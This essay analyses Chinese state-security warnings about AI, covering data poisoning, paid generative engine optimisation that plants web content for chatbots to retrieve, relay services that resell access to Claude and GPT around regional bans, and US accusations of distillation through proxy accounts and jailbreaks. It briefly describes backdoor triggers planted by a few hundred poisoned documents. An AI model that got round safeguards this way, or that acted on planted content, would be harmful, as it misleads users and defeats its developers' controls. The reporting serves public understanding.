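Zhang Xi, deputy dean of the cyberspace security school at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, thinks China is particularly vulnerable. He told China Daily that only 1.3 percent of the material in global training datasets is Chinese. Copyright restrictions make good text even scarcer, so Chinese developers fall back on machine translations and synthetic text, which add to the pollution. The 1.3 percent figure is unsourced, but the mechanism is plausible.

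Zhang also argued that people cannot inspect so much data by hand. He is right, because someone reading 400 tokens a minute without stopping would need about 70,000 years to finish DeepSeek-V3's training data.

Zou's other figures are harder to assess because they come from two studies he cites without naming. In one, 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73 percent. In the other, three manipulated image frames made self-driving cars mistake pedestrians for garbage bags, with collision rates of 92 percent in testing. The car experiment sounds more like tampering with camera input than with training data.

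Zhang also warned of campaigns to inject content that conflicts with China's "core socialist values". As an example, he cited foreign models that had produced separatist content about Xizang, the Chinese government's name for Tibet.

A model trained on foreign newspapers, histories and the websites of Tibetan exiles would produce answers about Tibet that Beijing rejects, even if nobody had poisoned its training data. To show poisoning, Zhang would have to identify documents that somebody planted to change the answers, and Zou's article mentions none.

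The ministry's definition of polluted data includes biased opinions as well as false information, so its security warning also covers political content. Doctors in different countries can check a statement about a vaccine against the same trials, but there is no similar way to decide whether an account of Tibet's political status is "polluted". An official who followed the definition could remove an invented drug trial and an unwelcome view of Tibet in the same round of data cleaning, and call both removals a safety measure.

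Later that month, Lan Xinzhen wrote in the state weekly *Beijing Review* that AI could fuel a "war of cognition" and that the ministry saw it as a potential "ideological instigator", language close to Global Times' summary of the July post on AI and ideological confrontation. Lan also counted a developer's failure to remove harmful text as data poisoning, which further blurs the distinction between an accident and an attack.

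Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, said in the China Daily article that also quoted Zhang that people might manipulate AI to mislead the public, undermine a competitor or test a system for weaknesses. He thought such acts were usually isolated rather than coordinated, but that together they could wear down public trust.

There has been at least one coordinated campaign to influence chatbots. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that a Russian network called Pravda had been influencing popular chatbots by publishing vast amounts of propaganda. The case shows that political actors can do what the ministry fears, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it to Chinese models.

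### April 2026: paying for a chatbot's recommendation

The best-documented Chinese case involved advertising. In March 2026, a reporter for state television's annual consumer-rights programme went undercover to investigate generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting a brand into chatbots' answers. According to the trade newsletter 数据猿, merchants paid GEO firms to spread articles full of chosen keywords across the internet so that chatbots would recommend their brands. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) treats the case as a matter of consumer trust and fair competition, and reports that the China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu responded with new standards and enforcement.

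On 21 April, the ministry described a trade in invented product descriptions, fake reviews and malicious comparisons, as 王 reported for state television. Some people in the trade wrote software or text, while others registered accounts, posted in bulk or manipulated rankings. The ministry said a small amount of such material could become a chatbot's "standard answer".

A GEO firm often does not need to affect a chatbot's training. Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the security company Antiy, told Global Times that a chatbot draws partly on its training and partly on pages it retrieves from the web. He gave the example of a maker of poor-quality food that publishes fake comparative tests. If the chatbot's search finds them, it may recommend the product to somebody who asks for a diet plan. This can work within hours, whereas text meant for training has no effect until a developer trains another model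 on it.

The ministry also warned of "model poisoning", in which an attacker alters the model itself, for instance through fine-tuning or a plug-in, so that a keyword makes it produce a prepared falsehood. Liu Yan, a security expert at Qi-Anxin, told Guo that 250 malicious documents could plant such a trigger in a model with 130 billion parameters, but the largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion. Liu also spoke of 250 seemingly normal articles, although every poisoned document in the study's main experiment contained a long run of gibberish.

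The ministry hedged its claims about foreign involvement. It wrote that data poisoning was often a weapon in commercial competition and "may even" involve espionage. It said that parts of the trade crossed borders, that foreign forces could easily exploit them, and that hostile forces abroad "may" use GEO to spread political rumours and smear the party and the government. In 王's report, the ministry names no country, organisation or incident. 数据猿 left out the "may" and reported the ministry as saying that hostile foreign forces were already using GEO to spread false information.

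## How the warnings fit the rivalry between the United States and China

The ministry seldom names a country in its AI posts, but the foreign models that Chinese developers most want are American, and their makers do not offer them in mainland China. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where customers may use its API, which lets other programs send requests to its models. The list includes Taiwan but not mainland China. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses the API or offers access to it outside the listed places. It does not explain why it leaves a place out.

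Many Chinese developers used OpenAI's tools despite its restrictions, through VPNs and other means. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote to some of them that it would start blocking their traffic. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gave the start date as 9 July. OpenAI said publicly only that it was taking "additional steps" to enforce an existing policy, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) called the motive unclear. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu AI posted notices urging OpenAI's customers to switch to them.

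Anthropic's terms already excluded China, but Chinese companies were still using its models through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, that these companies might build applications for the armed forces, and that they could catch up through distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. The argument about Chinese law, which Anthropic applied to customers, is the same one Western governments use against DeepSeek as a supplier.

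Relay services get around these restrictions by reselling access to many AI models through one account. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* summarises research published in May 2026 by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found relays trading openly on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram. Some sold access to Anthropic's Claude models for as little as a tenth of the official price. Customers pay in yuan and need no VPN. Operators keep prices low by registering accounts in bulk to collect free credits, splitting one subscription among dozens of people, or buying access with stolen card details.

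Programmers are an important part of the market. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post, notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top six places in one ranking of coding ability in June 2026.

### The post of 8 June 2026

The ministry's clearest warning about routes to foreign models is its post on these relays. The risk comes from the path a request takes:

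1. The customer pays the relay and receives a web address and a key, which he enters in his software where the developer's own would normally go.
2. His software sends the prompt to the relay's server. Encryption usually protects it on the way but ends at the server, so the relay can read and store everything, including any code or documents he attached.
3. The relay forwards the prompt to Anthropic, say, from one of its own accounts. Anthropic receives the text but sees the relay's account and not the customer's.
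4. The answer returns the same way, and the relay can read, keep or change it before passing it on.

The customer has therefore shown his work to both the relay and the American company, and anyone who hacks the relay or buys its records can see it too. But the relay hides his name from Anthropic unless the prompt reveals it, so a foreign intelligence service that obtained Anthropic's records would find it harder to identify him than if he had opened an account himself.

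In the full Chinese text, which Xinhua reprinted, the ministry alleged that "some" relays store users' data without proper encryption, or sell it to other AI developers for training. It said they also pass off cheap models as expensive ones, and contain back doors through which criminals could steal passwords or take control of a customer's device. The ministry also alleged that they send data to foreign servers without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose personal information, trade secrets or even state secrets.

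The ministry named no relay or victim and gave no figures. Still, a relay operator needs no special skill to copy prompts, and one charging a tenth of the official price has an obvious reason to substitute a weaker model. The claim about back doors is harder to assess without an example. The claim that data goes abroad needs little proof, because anyone who uses Claude through a relay sends data abroad. That doesn't show that a spy obtained the data, and the ministry didn't allege that one had. The post blames unqualified middlemen and mentions no foreign company or intelligence agency.

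The ministry advised users to remove private details and project information before using a relay, change keys regularly, switch off unneeded data sharing, and stop at once if strange charges appeared. It also advised choosing platforms with official connections and proper authorisation. No such platform offers Claude or GPT in mainland China, so a reader who followed this advice strictly would have only Chinese models left. The ministry did not say this, and it acknowledged that relays fill a gap in the market. TechRadar's headline that China "cracks down on Western models" greatly overstates the post, which did not ban anything.

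MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the post as a sign that Beijing is extending its scrutiny from AI developers to the services that connect users to their models. The ministry cited a national campaign against abuses in AI applications that the Cyberspace Administration had recently begun, which supports this interpretation.

### Washington's complaint about proxy accounts

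On 23 April 2026, about six weeks before the post, the White House had complained about similar channels. Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he described proxy accounts that evade detection and "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, and doubted that models built this way would be reliable.

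The best public figures come from the companies, such as Anthropic's statement, reported by Lawfare, that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so Anthropic must have used more than volume to identify the fraudulent accounts. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a House Foreign Affairs Committee report published a week before the memo found that Chinese users and firms had kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries.

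In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The quoted phrase means that the government probably knew about the distillation, which is a weaker charge than directing it.

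Washington was worried about Chinese companies collecting answers from American models, while the ministry was worried about the data Chinese users entered. Both concerns may apply to the relays' records. If a relay sells its customers' prompts and Claude's answers to a Chinese AI developer, the developer gets ready-made material for distillation. The ministry condemned the sale of user data for training as a breach of privacy, but did not say whether the data included the answers or who the buyers were.

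### How other governments warned about Chinese AI

Taiwan restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 through its Ministry of Digital Affairs' announcement *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, followed on 9 July with its *Warning* (2025). In March 2026 the FBI issued a public notice about foreign-developed apps. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order against DeepSeek, dated 24 July, became public in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The table compares these measures with the Ministry of State Security's June post.

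| Measure | Evidence cited | Legal argument | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, early 2025 | DeepSeek's Chinese origin; no technical findings | Rules of 2019 restrict products that endanger national cybersecurity | Covers government bodies, public schools and state companies, and extends to critical infrastructure |
| Czech warning, July 2025 | Analyses of DeepSeek's apps; partly classified information | Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services | Regulated organisations must rate the threat "High"; no outright ban |
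| FBI notice, March 2026 | General description of apps; none named | Chinese law may give the government access to data stored in China | None |
| DHS order, dated July 2026 | DeepSeek's privacy policy, app research, a congressional report | Chinese law, plus an American supply-chain law of 2018 | Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them, unless exempted |
| Ministry's relay post, June 2026 | Unnamed relays; no cases | Some relays lack approval to send data abroad | None |

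NÚKIB published by far the most technical detail. It found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sends some data unencrypted, uses an outdated encryption method and has its encryption keys written into its code. Anyone with the app and suitable tools can test these claims. The ministry has not offered evidence that can be tested this way for any of its accusations against foreign spies.

In its legal argument, the Czech agency NÚKIB cites a 2017 law that requires every Chinese citizen and organisation to support intelligence work. It also cites a 2021 rule that requires manufacturers to report security flaws within two days to the industry ministry, which passes them to the Ministry of State Security. NÚKIB also notes that APT31, a hacking group it links to the Ministry of State Security, has attacked a Czech foreign ministry network since 2022.

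Some of NÚKIB's other evidence is thin. It counts the founder's attendance at a symposium with Premier Li Qiang as a sign of deeper ties to the government, but the head of any successful Chinese company could attend such an event. NÚKIB's claim that China is "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence is a forecast. Masaryk University's *Warning* (2025) tells staff and students that the Czech measure is precautionary and doesn't respond to a specific incident. Neither NÚKIB nor the ministry, in its warning about the ChatGPT bug, showed that a foreign government had obtained a user's conversations.

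The FBI's notice is closer in style to the ministry's posts. The FBI told people to switch off unnecessary data sharing, download from official app stores, change passwords and report suspicious activity to its complaints website. It conceded that the risks "are not specific" to foreign apps. The ministry gave nearly the same advice in December 2025, but told people to report to its hotline instead of a website.

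The DHS order has much more force. Under the 2018 law, a federal council reviews the evidence and recommends an exclusion. DHS can then impose it on civilian agencies, the Defense Department on its own agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. Private citizens may still use DeepSeek (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

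The American and Czech measures differ over copies of DeepSeek's models that run on an organisation's own servers. If such a copy cannot contact DeepSeek, Beijing cannot use Chinese law to read what users type into it. NÚKIB therefore exempts open-source models deployed locally without any connection to the company's servers. The DHS order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", although the argument about data in China does not apply to a copy that cannot contact the company. DHS adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the software flaws Bot Mutiny describes are in the iPhone app. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

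The two sides disagree less about poisoned data. On 22 May 2025, 75 days before the ministry's post on polluted data, the NSA (2025) released the allied guidance that named poisoning as a risk. The ministry did not necessarily borrow the idea, since it had already warned about data poisoning in November 2023.

### Chen Yixin on Claude Mythos

The ministry's most direct reference to American AI came in the September 2026 article by its minister, Chen Yixin, which named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber without alleging that anyone had used either to attack China. Chen published it in the Cyberspace Administration's journal, where his 2023 article had also appeared. According to Martin, Chen saw the two models as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking because they could speed up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malicious code. Chen added that "some countries and organizations"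 could now find flaws in bulk and carry out complex attacks automatically.

Western governments share this fear. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that the most advanced models could reshape cyber operations within months. The threat to China is also fairly concrete. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) describes a small team in California that said it had used AI to build a self-spreading attack that could compromise millions of WeChat accounts.

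Chen did not mention China's own hacking. Days before his article appeared, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two apparent undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The report suggests that Anthropic's restrictions do not keep out every Chinese user.

Chen discussed six risks, including hacking, and put political security first. He also criticised American technology controls and "closed-source ecosystems", meaning AI models whose developers do not release them for others to run. The article thus contains support for each of the usual explanations of the ministry's warnings: real concern about security, help for domestic technology, and political control.

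### Security, industry and political control

More than one of these explanations can be true, and their relative importance differs from post to post. The dates alone do little to show which ones apply. The June post came 46 days after the White House memo, and the ministry's July 2025 post came a week after the Czech warning, but both governments issue so many warnings that almost any post will come soon after one. TechRadar raises the possibility of a "tit-for-tat" response but gives no evidence that one warning caused another.

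Security concerns explain most of the practical advice. Relay services can read prompts, open servers do leak data, and the FBI and NSA, which had no wish to help Beijing, gave comparable guidance. The ministry also criticised Chinese administrators and middlemen when it could have blamed foreigners. Security concerns are a weaker explanation for the undocumented accusations about deepfakes and foreign-run accounts. Those passages fit better with analysts' view that the ministry's WeChat account exists partly to spread suspicion of foreigners.

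The evidence for industrial motives comes mainly from Chen, who calls for AI to "be treated as a strategic industry" and for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" (translated in Cowhig, 2026). State media have also welcomed the departure of American competitors. Zhang Zhouxiang (2024) argued in the China Daily article *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* that OpenAI's blocking might push Chinese companies to innovate. The June advice about authorised platforms also favours Chinese models.

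However, a benefit to Chinese companies does not prove that the ministry wanted it, just as possible gains for American AI companies do not make the DHS order protectionist. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves closed their services to China. The ministry issued its March 2025 warning during the rush to install DeepSeek, when a promoter of Chinese AI might have kept quiet, and its OpenClaw guidelines a year later, just as Baidu and Tencent were preparing business versions. If American agencies are right about distillation, a real crackdown on relays could even deprive some Chinese developers of training material. Industrial policy seems to be a real aim of Chen's article but a poor explanation for most of the posts.

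Political control is a better-supported explanation. Chen wrote that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", and the ministry's definition of polluted data includes biased opinions. China also requires public-facing AI services to pass a government security review and register before launch. These requirements affect the models' answers. NÚKIB notes, for example, that DeepSeek refuses to provide information about the events in Tiananmen Square. Relays let users reach foreign models that have never gone through this process, so a ministry charged with political security would have reason to dislike relays even if they encrypted everything perfectly.

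Yet the June post does not make that argument or criticize what foreign models might tell Chinese users about politics. According to press accounts, the March 2025 warning about open servers was just as technical. Chen's article and parts of the July and August 2025 posts state the political motive explicitly. In the relay warning, that motive can only be inferred from the ministry's wider role.
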